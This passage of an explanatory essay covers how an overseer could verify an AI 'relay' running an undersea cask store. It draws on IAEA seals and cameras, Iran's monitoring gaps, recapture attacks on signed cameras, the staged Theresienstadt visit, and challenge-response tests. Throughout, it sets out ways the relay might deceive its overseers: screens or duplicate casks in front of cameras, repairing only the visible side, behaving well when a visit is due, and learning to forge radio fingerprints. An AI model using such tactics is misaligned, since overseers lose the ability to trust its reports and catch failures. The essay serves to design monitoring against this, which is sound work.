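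A seal is supposed to show afterwards whether somebody got into a container, not to keep anybody out. Its unique markings identify the container it belongs to. In the handbook, a sealing system consists of the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal itself, and an inspector must examine all three. If a robot has cut through the base of cask 412, an intact seal on the lid is no evidence that the contents are untouched.

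*Passive* seals have no electronics. For many years, inspectors usually had to remove them and send them to headquarters for examination. In 2009, the agency checked 19,662 seals this way and 8,532 in place. Nuclear Engineering International describes the agency's newer passive seal, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched on its surface. An inspector can check it on the spot with a special lens and software. *Electronic* seals typically send light through an optical fibre and record the time of any interruption. The agency can read some of them remotely.

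Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers each plausible removal route with two independent devices, such as two types of seal or a seal and a camera, so that no single act of tampering or single fault would defeat both. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil, perhaps the nearest real counterpart to the casks.

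The agency schedules many of its visits, but its standard agreement with states also lets it make some routine inspections at random, without warning. Under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement in force in 144 states as of June 2025, inspectors can ask to see other places. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

### Continuity of knowledge and the gaps in Iran

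Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on an old measurement. If an inspector weighs a cask, seals it, and finds both the seal and the cask intact a year later, the inspector doesn't need to weigh it again. This is *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that starts from something inspectors verified and rules out unnoticed changes since. It ends if inspectors lose either the original measurement or the record.

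Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and of two of their main components, rotors and bellows. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement altogether in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and will not be able to restore it.

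Later access doesn't fix this, because Iran kept making centrifuges out of sight. Returning inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they can't know whether those are all of them without knowing how many Iran made while the cameras were gone. Iran's production records might help, but the agency used cameras so that it wouldn't have to trust those records.

The second gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections on June 13 and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation in July. This time the agency had a recent starting point. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kg of that portion.

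A year later, the IAEA had no newer figure than that estimate. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, says the agency can't provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". The agency had fallen back on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Such images can't show what a vehicle is carrying.

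The uranium gap is bad, but it may be easier to repair than the centrifuge gap. If inspectors return, they can measure the uranium there and compare it with the earlier total. If the amounts match, that would settle most of the question, though inspectors would still want to know whether anyone had moved the material or enriched it further. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because the missing uranium might be in a secret plant or under the rubble of a bombed one.

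Inspectors never established continuity of knowledge at Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran maintains that talks on monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), although inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that, as of November 19, Iran had not allowed inspectors back to the bombed sites.

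Both kinds of gap can occur at the store. If a storm cuts the cable for three months, the overseer can later send someone to check the seals, weigh the 1,000 casks and compare the weights with the original figures. But if the robots have a workshop that can make replacement shells, the shells are like the centrifuges, because after three months without monitoring no visit can establish how many the robots made or where the spares are. The overseer should therefore protect the workshop's record most carefully, even though the casks are what matters.

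The agency's treatment of missing evidence is also worth copying. In January 2026 it told Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place. It did not have to prove diversion to say this. In the same way, the overseer can decide in advance that a cask with a broken record counts as unverified until someone checks it again, whatever caused the break, so that a relay gains nothing from a power cut that interrupts the record.

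### How often people defeat seals

A seal opened and restored without a trace is worse than Iran's visible removal of the cameras, because the inspector keeps relying on a record that is no longer reliable.

The published evidence on tamper-evident devices is discouraging. *Hacking Tamper-Evident Devices* (Schneier, 2011) reports on a conference talk in which Jamie Schwettmann and Eric Michaud explained how to get past each of a long list of commercial devices with common items or simple tools. A reader's comment under the post quotes a 2002 presentation by Roger Johnston of Los Alamos National Laboratory. His team studied 198 seals, from cheap and simple to expensive and high-tech, and showed that all of them could be defeated quickly with low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

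That finding shows what skilled people can do when they try to defeat a seal, but not how often anyone does so in practice. Field statistics can't show that either, since they would count a perfectly restored seal as intact. The finding also leaves open how closely an inspector would have looked, which makes a large difference to the protection a seal gives. Another of Schneier's readers, who used to inspect seals on shipping containers, mostly checked that a seal was there and that its number matched the paperwork. A third had inspected the seals on a vault and had received a two-hour lecture on what to look for.

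An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticizes the IAEA for adopting seals designed for use inside the United States with very minor changes. At an American plant, the operator normally wants the seals to work, and guards protect them from outsiders and the occasional dishonest employee. In an international inspection, the operator is the suspect, and may have a national laboratory and months of privacy in which to defeat the seals. The agency's newer passive seal addresses part of this criticism, because its designers worked from the agency's own requirements.

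The overseer should assume that the relay could eventually defeat any passive seal on its own, because it has precise robots, no visitors and 1,000 seals of the same kind to practise on. Using different types of seal on different casks would make practice less useful, and the overseer should keep all spare seals on land. An electronic seal that signs its status with a fresh nonce is harder to imitate, as long as its key stays secret, but the relay could still leave that seal intact and break through the cask wall.

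### Who installs and services the instruments

*Containment and Surveillance* (2008) examines an agreement that lets the IAEA apply its own seals and install its own cameras only if the detailed arrangements with the state provide for it. The overseer of a new store is in a stronger position, because they can make the instruments a condition of switching the relay on. Their own contractor can install the cameras and seals, record the public keys and camera positions, and weigh the casks before the relay controls any robots. An overseer who adds instruments later has to trust the relay's account of everything that happened before then.

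Servicing the cameras is harder. Batteries run down, lenses collect silt, and sending a ship with a human crew is expensive. If the cameras have a sealed core like the IAEA's, the relay's robots can change a battery or a lamp without access to the key. They would still handle everything outside the core, including the lens and the bracket that aims the camera. The overseer should supply every spare part, have the old parts sent back for examination, and compare the camera's view before and after the work. If the core needs opening, the whole camera should be brought to land.

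The seismic scheme let the treaty host read the data because a sovereign state had a right to know what was leaving its territory. This may be unnecessary at the store, where the relay has no comparable claim to read the cameras' output. The cameras can therefore encrypt their pictures as well as sign them, as the IAEA's can. The relay could not then use the pictures to find blind spots, though it could still work out a good deal from the cameras' positions.

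The company that owns the store may reasonably object to this for fear of leaked trade secrets or, if the overseer is a regulator, false accusations. Simmons's second channel would address the fear of false accusations by having the company add its own signing unit, so the regulator can't fabricate evidence of a cracked cask. People at the company should hold that unit's private key, because if they leave it with the relay, the relay could publish it and cast doubt on the company's half of the evidence.

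### Inspections by the relay's own robots

Inspections by the relay's own robots can't count as inspections of the relay. A robot already at the store can photograph the seal on cask 412, read the pattern and report a match, but this is one more relayed observation, and the relay may have kept a picture of the pattern from the day of installation. Robot visits can still catch wear and accidents, and a careful relay would make them for that reason.

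Sending the seal itself to land is better than sending a picture of it. The robot cuts the seal off, a supply ship brings it up, and the overseer examines it under a microscope, as the agency's headquarters did with thousands of seals a year. The relay would then have to defeat a physical seal and couldn't substitute a stored image. This still covers only one of the three parts of a sealing system. The overseer would learn that the seal is genuine and shows no tampering, but not whether its wire was still closed around cask 412 when the robot cut it, or whether the cask had another opening.

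For that, the overseer needs a visitor that doesn't depend on the relay. This could be a diver, or a remotely operated vehicle that the overseer's own people control from a ship through their own cable and that uses its own lights and scales. The relay's robots should stay parked during the visit, partly because they could otherwise move casks from the unchecked rows to the checked ones. A later section describes physical tests that the overseer can also use between visits, such as monitoring a closed room with radio waves.

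### A relay that expects the visit

Arms control works on the assumption that the other side will cheat when it is confident of not being caught. A relay that fits this assumption would behave well whenever a visit is due. It would pass an announced inspection just as an honest relay would, so a pass doesn't help the overseer tell which of the two it has. The inspection is still worth making because it establishes the condition of the casks on that day and provides a new starting point for continuity of knowledge.

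The overseer can learn how the relay behaved between visits only by arriving before the relay can hide what it did. If the relay needs six hours to put a cask back in place, two days' warning gives it plenty of time. The warning may be long on the seabed, because a ship takes time to reach the site and its engines are audible under water. A relay that can read the company's email or book its ships may know weeks ahead, so the people who plan inspections shouldn't use any system that the relay, or another copy of the same AI, can access.

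Even perfect surprise is weak by itself. Suppose the relay leaves cask 412 open for 30 days in a 360-day year, and inspectors arrive without any warning on four days, each chosen at random. The chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days is 1 − (330/360)⁴, or about 29%, and that assumes they look at cask 412 each time. (How many casks they need to look at is a question for the section on selective showing.)

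If the relay had to break a seal to open the cask and can't restore that seal, an inspector who examines the cask on any later date will find the damage, even if the visit was announced and the relay had the six hours it needs to put the cask back. Surprise then matters mostly for misconduct that leaves no mark, such as running the pumps too hard or leaving a leak alarm switched off. To catch that, the overseer can put inspectors aboard some of the regular supply ships, chosen at random. The relay will hear every ship but won't know which ones carry an inspector.

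## Staged scenes in front of genuine sensors

An inspector who reaches cask 412 can weigh it and look behind it, but a camera records only the light that enters its lens, and at the store the relay controls what is in front of that lens. Even if nobody has tampered with the camera, its key has never leaked, and its signature on this morning's picture is valid, the picture could show a steel copy of the cask or last year's photograph of it on a screen. The signature covers the pixel values, which would be genuine in either case.

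Designers of signing systems accept this limit. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system that confirms a registered device captured a picture but does not verify "scene truthfulness" or "staging authenticity". Apple's security engineers aim for an authenticated image that corresponds to the scene the user actually photographed, and a reference image of a television screen would meet that goal.

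Staging takes several forms, and a check that exposes one of them may do nothing about another.

| Form of staging | Example at the store | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recapture | A screen in front of the camera shows an intact cask | Depth, focus and traces of the screen |
| False stimulus | A loudspeaker plays normal pump noise to an underwater microphone | A sensor that works on a different principle |
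| Substituted object | An empty shell carries the number 412 | Weight, seals and surface marks |
| Prepared place | Robots mend only the side of the cask that the camera sees | Views and visits the relay can't predict |

A false stimulus exploits the way a particular instrument measures, and a person standing beside it might notice nothing. For example, the relay could chill the water around a temperature probe while the cask next to it warms up. Such tricks can be cheap. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports a physical attack on image-recognition software that costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to set up. It also describes a defence that detects the attack with an F1-score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 99%. But it is specific to that attack, so the overseer has to anticipate the attack before installing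 the defence.

### Photographing a screen

In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) study recapture as an attack on cameras that sign their pictures. In one example, they edited a wallet out of a photograph, displayed the result on a television and photographed the screen with a phone. If the phone signs its pictures, the false picture gets a valid signature. Unlike injecting false data behind the lens, recapture doesn't require opening the camera.

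The relay could do the same with a retouched picture of cask 412 on a panel fixed in front of the camera. It could also leave part of the scene real, for example by having a robot arm move in front of a screen showing a row of intact casks. Liu and colleagues call this a partial recapture.

In one test, 43 participants each tried to tell eight original photographs from eight recaptures, which were photographs of images shown on large, high-quality televisions. The average score was 50.15%, about what guessing would give. The participants knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, so an overseer working through 1,000 routine pictures would probably do no better.

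Checking software can make this problem worse. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that gives a picture a green light if it carries a valid Content Credential from a trusted issuer. The app automatically looks for the invisible watermarks that some AI image generators add, but only if the picture has no credential. A certified camera pointed at a screen would produce a valid credential, so the app would show green and skip the automatic watermark check. Loth and colleagues list screen capture among the problems they have not solved.

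### Depth, focus and noise

The obvious way to detect a screen is to check whether the scene is flat, but flatness alone proves little because walls and floors are flat too. Some phones can measure flatness with a *time-of-flight* sensor, which sends out light and uses the light that returns to calculate the distance to each part of the scene.

The Scoop system therefore compares two depth maps of the same picture. The time-of-flight sensor measures one, and a neural network estimates the other from the colour photograph alone. For a photograph of a wall, both maps are flat. For a photograph of a screen showing a row of casks, the sensor measures a flat surface but the network estimates a deep scene, and the software highlights the mismatch. The method works because the network makes the same error as a person, estimating depth as if the image on the screen were a real scene. When the television's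 frame was visible, the networks that Liu and colleagues tried recognised a flat surface, but without the frame they estimated depth from whatever was on the screen.

Sony sells a related check, Camera Verify, to news organizations. Sony says its cameras capture the image and the depth data along a single light axis. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links the depth check to the autofocus system. PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025) reports that Sony extended its verification service from photographs to video in October 2025, again with a depth check. Sony describes the video check as highly accurate but doesn't give an accuracy figure.

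Focus can reveal depth because light from one point passes through different parts of the lens. In many autofocus sensors, some or all pixels have two halves, which receive light from opposite sides of the lens. An out-of-focus point appears in slightly different places in the two images these halves form, and the size of the shift indicates its distance. If the picture appears to show casks receding but every point measures nearly the same distance away, the camera is probably pointed at something flat.

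The pixels of any sensor respond slightly differently to light, which leaves a faint noise pattern in its pictures. This pattern can help expose pixels that came from somewhere else, but it is less helpful for detecting a recapture, because the genuine sensor adds its own noise to that picture too. An analyst has to find other evidence, such as noise from the camera that took the displayed picture, brightness adjustments that two cameras applied in turn, or *moiré*, the ripples that appear when a screen's grid interferes with a sensor's grid.

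Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the company's private fraud analysis of raw sensor data looks for pictures of screens. He calls such pictures a common attack, and specialist capture apps have been checking for them for some time. Until Apple clarifies this, an overseer should assume that a reference image could be a picture of a screen.

### How often the checks work

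The Scoop tests are the most detailed published measurements of a depth check. The full set had 44 ordinary scenes and 78 recapture scenarios, which used televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. Liu and colleagues also ran the system on the 16 photographs that people had judged.

| Who or what judged | Recaptures caught | Genuine scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, 16 photographs | 44.19% | about 44% |
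| iPhone 14 Pro, same 16 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus, same 16 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, full set | 94.81% | about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro with coarser depth data, full set | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus, full set | 74.03% | 17.78% |

Two of the false-alarm figures here differ from those printed in the paper. The paper gives 0.02% for the iPhone on the full set, but one false alarm among 44 scenes would be more than 2%, so 0.02 is probably a fraction that was never converted to a percentage. The paper also gives 56.1% for people, but this fits their average score only if it is the share of genuine photographs they judged correctly, which means they wrongly flagged about 44%.

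False alarms matter a great deal at the store because the overseer can't send a ship to investigate each one. If the store sends 1,000 honest pictures a month, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false warnings, and a 17.78% rate would produce about 178. The overseer could ask for another picture from a different position, but that many false warnings would still help a relay hide one bad cask, since the real warning would be harder to pick out.

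The method also has limits. The phones' depth sensors worked only to about 8 metres. The system can't detect a recapture of something that is itself flat, such as the doctored contract Liu and colleagues mention, or a full-size model with the right shape. At the store, the flat things would include a pressure reading on a display panel.

Other detectors use only the picture. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to recognise photographs of screens from traces such as moiré, uneven lighting, colour shifts and lost sharpness. The paper reports that an earlier detector, based on edge blur, caught more than 99% of recaptures, but only in controlled tests on LCD screens. It also notes that high-resolution 4K and OLED screens leave fainter traces. Detectors trained on older displays may miss newer ones, which is a serious weakness against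 a relay because whoever stages the scene also chooses the screen.

These rates also come from tests in which nobody was trying to beat the detector. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make signed recaptures of fake images that get past both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors at once. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) defeated checks that rely on a separate infrared depth sensor, in both photographs and video. The paper proposes measuring depth with the split pixels of the colour sensor itself, so that the depth and the picture come from the same light. In the paper's experiments, this caught every recapture and rejected no genuine picture. The result is promising, but it comes from the defence's own designers, and other people have yet to attack it.

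The overseer of the casks has an advantage over a newspaper, which receives pictures of places it has never measured. The store's cameras can stay fixed, and the casks shouldn't move. When the contractor installs the cameras, they can record the distance to every visible surface. The overseer can then compare each later depth map with that record, without needing a neural network to estimate how deep the scene should look. A screen in front of camera 7 would be at the wrong distance, even if it showed a flat gauge and stood only a few centimetres in front of the real one. The instrument would have to suit the site. Water absorbs infrared light strongly, so a phone's depth sensor would detect very little, while sonar or a green laser would reach further. The depth readings would also need signatures, or the relay could send the old map again.

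### Recognising generated footage

The relay needs only an old photograph and some retouching to fake a still picture. A video of a robot circling cask 412 would be harder to assemble from the archive, so the relay would probably generate it and play it on the screen.

Filming a screen can make generated video harder to recognise. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested deepfake detectors, programs that look for AI-made or altered video, on footage that phones had recorded from several kinds of screen. The detectors performed worse on this footage than on the original files. The best one averaged an AUC of 84.5% across the screens. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing would give 50%. At 84.5%, the detector rates the genuine video as more suspicious in about one pair in six. This is accurate enough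 to help sort a large number of clips, but far too inaccurate to certify that a particular clip is genuine.

A recaptured fake therefore loses some traces of the generator and picks up traces of the screen. The overseer should run both kinds of detector, so the relay must evade both at once. Park and colleagues showed that a capable attacker can do this. The relay would also have time to practise, which would be easier if it could obtain the overseer's detectors or see which pictures they reject.

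People are unlikely to fill the gap. Participants in the Scoop study looked for screens in still photographs, so their scores don't measure how well people recognise synthetic video. Video offers more clues, because near objects should shift against far ones as the camera moves, but Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker can also move the camera and the screen to create an illusion of movement. Loth and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that fatigue lowered people's detection of fake content by 10.2 percentage points. Few people know how silt should drift past a cask, and someone watching the six-hundredth such clip of the month is unlikely to notice that the drift is wrong.

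### An intact duplicate

Depth checks that rule out screens would still pass the painted shell if the robots built it to the dimensions of cask 412. The shell would have the right depth, cast the right shadow, and look convincing from every side. A deepfake detector would also find no fault, because the picture is an unaltered image of a real object.

The overseer has to check instead whether this is the same object as before. Welds, scratches and casting flaws are hard to copy exactly, so the contractor could photograph several small patches of each cask before the relay takes over and keep the photographs off any system the relay can read. The overseer would later ask for close-ups of some of the patches. The relay could cut those patches out of the real cask and weld them to the shell, although the new welds might show. It could also keep the real cask and remove its contents, which only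 weighing or a radiation measurement would reveal.

If the casks differ only in their painted numbers, the relay may be able to reuse one good cask instead of a duplicate, repainting its number and photographing it again in the next position. Photographing all the positions at the same moment would prevent this, as would surface marks that nobody can repaint.

It is even easier to repair only the part the camera sees. Camera 7 views cask 412 from the north, and a crack runs from the north side round to the south. The robots fill and paint the northern half of the crack. This differs from choosing a misleading angle, because the view was fair when the overseer chose it and the relay then changed the cask to suit it. The relay may not intend to deceive anyone. If the company rewards it for pictures without cracks, training may teach it to mend the cracks that appear in pictures, just as the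 grasping robot learned to satisfy the people watching it. The overseer might then see steady improvement while the south side gets worse.

### The visit to Theresienstadt

The best-known staged inspection took place at Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp the SS ran in occupied Czechoslovakia. Danish authorities had pressed for a visit because the Germans had deported Jews there from Denmark. On June 23, 1944, the SS received Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross and two Danish officials, Frants Hvass and Eigil Juel Henningsen.

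The SS had prepared for months. It made prisoners plant gardens, paint houses and renovate barracks, and had a playground and a music pavilion built. In May it deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz, which made the ghetto look less crowded. It planned the visitors' route, arranged what they would see along it, including a children's opera, and told the prisoners how to behave.

The visitors kept to the route, accompanied by SS officers. They didn't question prisoners in private or insist on seeing the living quarters elsewhere in the ghetto. Rossel took photographs. In his report, he described a town living an almost normal life and stated that people sent to Theresienstadt were not normally deported further. That autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 prisoners from there to Auschwitz, where most of them died. Decades later, Rossel told the filmmaker Claude Lanzmann that he would sign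 the report again.

The photographs Rossel took that day showed real people in a real place, and a modern signature and depth map would have confirmed this. The most important evidence was the absence of people whom the SS had just sent away, which a closer look at the gardens would not have revealed. To notice it, the visitors would have needed a list of names from before the preparations and an account of where each person was now. They would also have needed to choose their own route on the day and speak with prisoners who had no reason to fear the consequences, which the SS would hardly have allowed. If the SS had refused, Rossel could at least have reported the refusal.

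A visit to the store needs the same precautions, except for the private interviews. The overseer should bring the installation records, wait until arrival to decide which rows to examine, and ask for an account of everything that has left the site since the last count.

### Whether staging costs too much

Staging a scene is much harder than lying, but that does not rule it out. A false sentence takes the relay no effort, and software can produce false pictures in bulk. Staging takes materials and labour, has to look right whenever somebody checks, and leaves physical evidence for a later visitor to find. Liu and colleagues write that a recapture requires the attacker to set up a scene physically, whereas purely digital fakes need very little human involvement. They nevertheless judge the cost "not prohibitive", because a television and a phone mount are enough.

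The argument from expense is weaker still when the relay runs the site. Its robots are already there, its workshop has steel and paint, and no visitor is due for months. Much of a human forger's expense comes from getting to the place, hiring help and avoiding witnesses, none of which the relay has to do. The SS also used unpaid labour during the months it spent staging Theresienstadt.

The effort needed to stage a scene still matters, but it should be compared with the effort of an honest repair. Suppose a full repair of one cask takes 60 robot-hours, a convincing shell takes 40, and a patch on the visible side takes 10. A relay trying to produce clean pictures with the least effort would choose the patch. If the overseer varies the views so that a patch no longer works, the shell saves only 20 hours over an honest repair. If the overseer also checks surface marks and weight, the shell may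 take 100 hours, and the repair becomes the easier way to get a good picture. This works only while repair is possible. Once the contents of cask 412 have leaked into the sea, they cannot be put back, and a relay trying to hide the loss may use almost any number of robot-hours to do so.

The relay has to stage only the casks that have something wrong with them, so physical staging is a realistic way to hide a few failures but a poor way to hide widespread failure. Three patches would take 30 hours, about 4% of one robot's time in a 30-day month. Four hundred patches would take 4,000 hours, or more than five robots working around the clock for that month, and the overseer might notice that other work had stopped. A screen doesn't have this limit, because a robot can carry the same one from camera to camera. Depth checks are therefore worth installing even though a steel shell would pass them.

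The overseer can also make a scene harder to stage by controlling supplies. The store doesn't need large display panels and may not need enough spare steel for a second cask. The relay writes the inventory at the store, but people on land load the supply ships and can keep their own list of everything they send.

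## Testing a scene with signals the observer chooses

The overseer can make staging harder by sending an unpredictable signal into the scene, such as a radio pulse or a flicker in the floodlights, and checking what comes back. For this *challenge-response* test, the overseer must know, or be able to work out, what a genuine scene would return.

In the tests below, the observer chooses a signal that acts on the scene itself, so the response depends on what is there. A nonce doesn't do this, because the camera's chip answers it, and the answer would be just as valid with a painted shell in front of the lens. In these tests, an old recording will show the wrong response unless the relay guessed the signal. In the strictest tests, the response must also arrive before the relay could compute it or fetch it from elsewhere.

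Each test fails if the relay takes over a particular part of it. Depending on the test, that part may be the emitter that sends the signal, the secret that makes the signal unpredictable, the clock that times the reply, or the *enrolment*, the first measurement that shows the overseer what a genuine reply looks like.

### A room with twenty mirrors

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) tried this on a closed room, with arms control in mind. About 70% of the world's nuclear weapons are in storage, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*. Satellites can't see into the vaults, and a state may refuse to allow foreign cameras inside. A radio measurement can show, without producing a picture of the weapons, that nothing in a vault has moved.

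The researchers used a steel container 6 metres long with empty steel drums inside. One antenna sent a radio signal to another outside its line of sight, so the signal arrived only after bouncing off the walls, the drums and 20 small aluminium mirrors. Reflections that take different paths reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the frequency and the length of each path. The researchers measured the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz, and these measurements formed the room's fingerprint.

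A host could easily record a fixed fingerprint and replay it. In this system, a motor turns each mirror to any of 200 positions, and different combinations give different fingerprints. The test runs like this:

1. Enrolment. The overseer visits once, installs the mirrors and antennas, and seals the room. They then try many random combinations of mirror positions and store each one with its fingerprint in a secret list.
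2. Challenge. From home, the overseer picks a combination from the list and sends it to the site.
3. Reply. The host sets the mirrors, measures the fingerprint and returns it within an agreed time. Setting and measuring took about 0.4 seconds in the experiment.
4. Comparison. The overseer calculates the distance between the new fingerprint *a* and the stored one *b*, √Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)², and accepts the reply if the distance is small enough.
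5. Deletion. The overseer removes that combination from the list and never uses it again.

The challenges have to come often, perhaps once a minute, or the host could tamper with the room between them. The overseer can mix in random combinations that aren't on the list, because the host can't tell which replies the overseer can check. Even without these, one challenge a minute for a year requires only 525,600 entries, which the equipment could record in about two and a half days.

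Fingerprints also vary with measurement noise, temperature and humidity. The researchers measured this variation over four weeks and set the threshold at its mean plus three standard deviations. They then moved one drum in small steps, starting at 0.25 mm. A shift of about 1 mm raised the average mismatch above the threshold, and a shift of about 7.5 mm changed the fingerprint as much as removing the drum did.

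The article reports this threshold but not the rates of false alarms and missed changes. If the normal variation followed a bell curve, an undisturbed room would exceed the threshold about once in 740 challenges, or about twice a day at one challenge a minute. An overseer would therefore want several bad replies in a row before sending a ship. The overseer would also have to allow for slow temperature drifts, which could produce the same pattern.

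The fingerprint shows that nothing has moved, but it can miss damage. A hairline crack is far narrower than the radio wavelengths (about 3 to 10 cm), and because the waves reflect off steel, a cask could lose its contents without changing the reflected signal much. The method would not work on the open seabed, where seawater absorbs such waves within centimetres and the robots are always moving. It would suit a dry, sealed storeroom, such as one holding the spare steel that the relay could turn into false casks.

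### Faking the fingerprint

A dishonest host might record the reply to every possible challenge. Neighbouring mirror positions give similar fingerprints, and a mirror had to turn by about 44° before the change was reliably detectable. This leaves about 8 useful positions for each of the 20 mirrors, or roughly 10¹⁸ (8²⁰) combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, recording them all would take about 15 billion years.

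The host might also build a copy of the room. Tobisch and colleagues suggest making the room harder to copy by adding objects with complicated random shapes, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil. The overseer could make them just before sealing the room, so the host would have no time to study them.

Simulating the room on a computer would not require building anything, but an accurate enough simulation would have to divide the space into cells about a hundredth of a wavelength across. Even for this small container, it would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within a few seconds. The largest such simulations on supercomputers at the time handled about a billion.

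The most practical attack was machine learning, in which the host measures the replies to many challenges and trains a model to predict the rest. The researchers tried several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million measurements, which took up to seven days to collect. A neural network did best, but with 16 to 20 mirrors and about a million measurements, it still couldn't predict replies closely enough to pass. (The researchers counted the system as broken once the average prediction error fell below the threshold, which favours the attacker.) But its errors shrank steadily with more data. Extending that trend, the researchers estimated that breaking a system with 16 mirrors would take about 3 million measurements, or two weeks of work, and breaking one with 20 would take about 11 million, or eight weeks.

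Eight weeks is a short time for a relay that runs a store for decades. It has the mirrors and antennas to itself, and answering one challenge a minute leaves more than 59 seconds of each minute for its own measurements. Adding mirrors helps, but the data needed grows only as a power of the number of mirrors, not exponentially. The two estimates imply roughly the sixth power, so the relay might need about eight years to learn the responses with 40 mirrors. This is a rough guess, since both estimates are extrapolations. Rearranging the foil and recording a new list at every visit would be safer, because the relay would have to start learning again.

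The system doesn't need a secret key or a tamper-resistant sensor at the site. The relay can operate the emitter, the mirrors and the receiver, because it gains nothing by measuring badly. But it must not control the enrolment or see the list. If a cask is already missing on the day of enrolment, the replies recorded as correct will be those of a room without it.

### Witness objects

The mirrors apply an older idea on the scale of a room. Rührmair (2014), in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, asked how someone could prove a physical fact over a digital connection without a secret key or a trusted sensor at their end. In these proofs, the overseer makes a *witness object* whose response to a challenge depends on the fact, measures the object in private, and then hands it over.

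The object used for temperature is a microchip. Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect, and some designs turn these differences into a unique pattern of responses to input signals, called challenges. Engineers call such a chip a *physical unclonable function*, or PUF. They normally discard the challenges whose responses change with temperature, but Rührmair uses them. In one existing design, between 5.81% and 9.9% of the challenge-response pairs depended on temperature and were fairly stable at any one temperature.

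The overseer would first bring the chip to each of *k* temperatures and list its answers to random challenges. If the relay later claims that the chip is at 4°C, the overseer would send *n* challenges from the 4°C part of the list, compare the new answers with the recorded ones, and erase those entries. Allowing for *w* checks requires a list of *w* · *n* · *k* entries. Monthly checks for 30 years, with 50 challenges each and 20 temperature levels, would need 360 × 50 × 20 = 360,000 entries.

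This would expose a relay that had replaced the probe with a fixed resistor, but not one that kept the chip somewhere cool, because the proof covers only the chip's temperature. Cameras are even harder to test because one with *p* pixels and *s* brightness levels can record *s*ᵖ different images, too many to list. Rührmair suggests testing each pixel separately, which makes the list long but feasible.

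Other witness objects use light. If a laser shines through two blocks of cloudy material, the pattern it makes depends on the gap between them. This can show small distances very precisely, but not distances of metres. To let the relay prove that it has destroyed a block, the overseer encloses a second block inside the first. The relay answers challenges for the pair, melts or dissolves the outer block, and then answers challenges for the inner one. At the store, the overseer could use this to check that the relay had destroyed a used seal and not kept it to practise on.

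Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*, report successful proof-of-concept experiments with the optical and chip-based versions. As with the mirrors, the relay can handle all the equipment, as long as it didn't make the objects and hasn't seen the lists.

### A code in the floodlights

The overseer can also use light to test a video. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) make a lamp flicker very slightly in a secret, random-looking pattern. Any camera in the room then records the pattern without special equipment. They tried the method in nine real settings, including a public event where nobody in an audience of more than 100 noticed the flicker.

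For one pixel of a still scene, the recorded brightness at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*)) · *r* + *n*(*t*),

where *l* is the lamp's steady brightness, *c*(*t*) is the code, *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera by way of that point, and *n*(*t*) is noise. An analyst who knows the code multiplies each frame by the code's value at that moment, adds up the results and divides by the sum of *c*(*t*)². The steady light and the noise have no connection with the code, so they nearly cancel out and leave an estimate of *r*.

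Doing this for every pixel gives a *code image*, which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were on. An object pasted into the video usually appears black in it, because the object never reflected the lamp. The analyst can also date the footage by sliding the known code along the video to find where it fits. A cut appears as a jump in the matching position. In one test, the researchers edited an interview so that the guest seemed to support fake political videos. The code showed that the guest had spoken those answers before the interviewer asked the questions.

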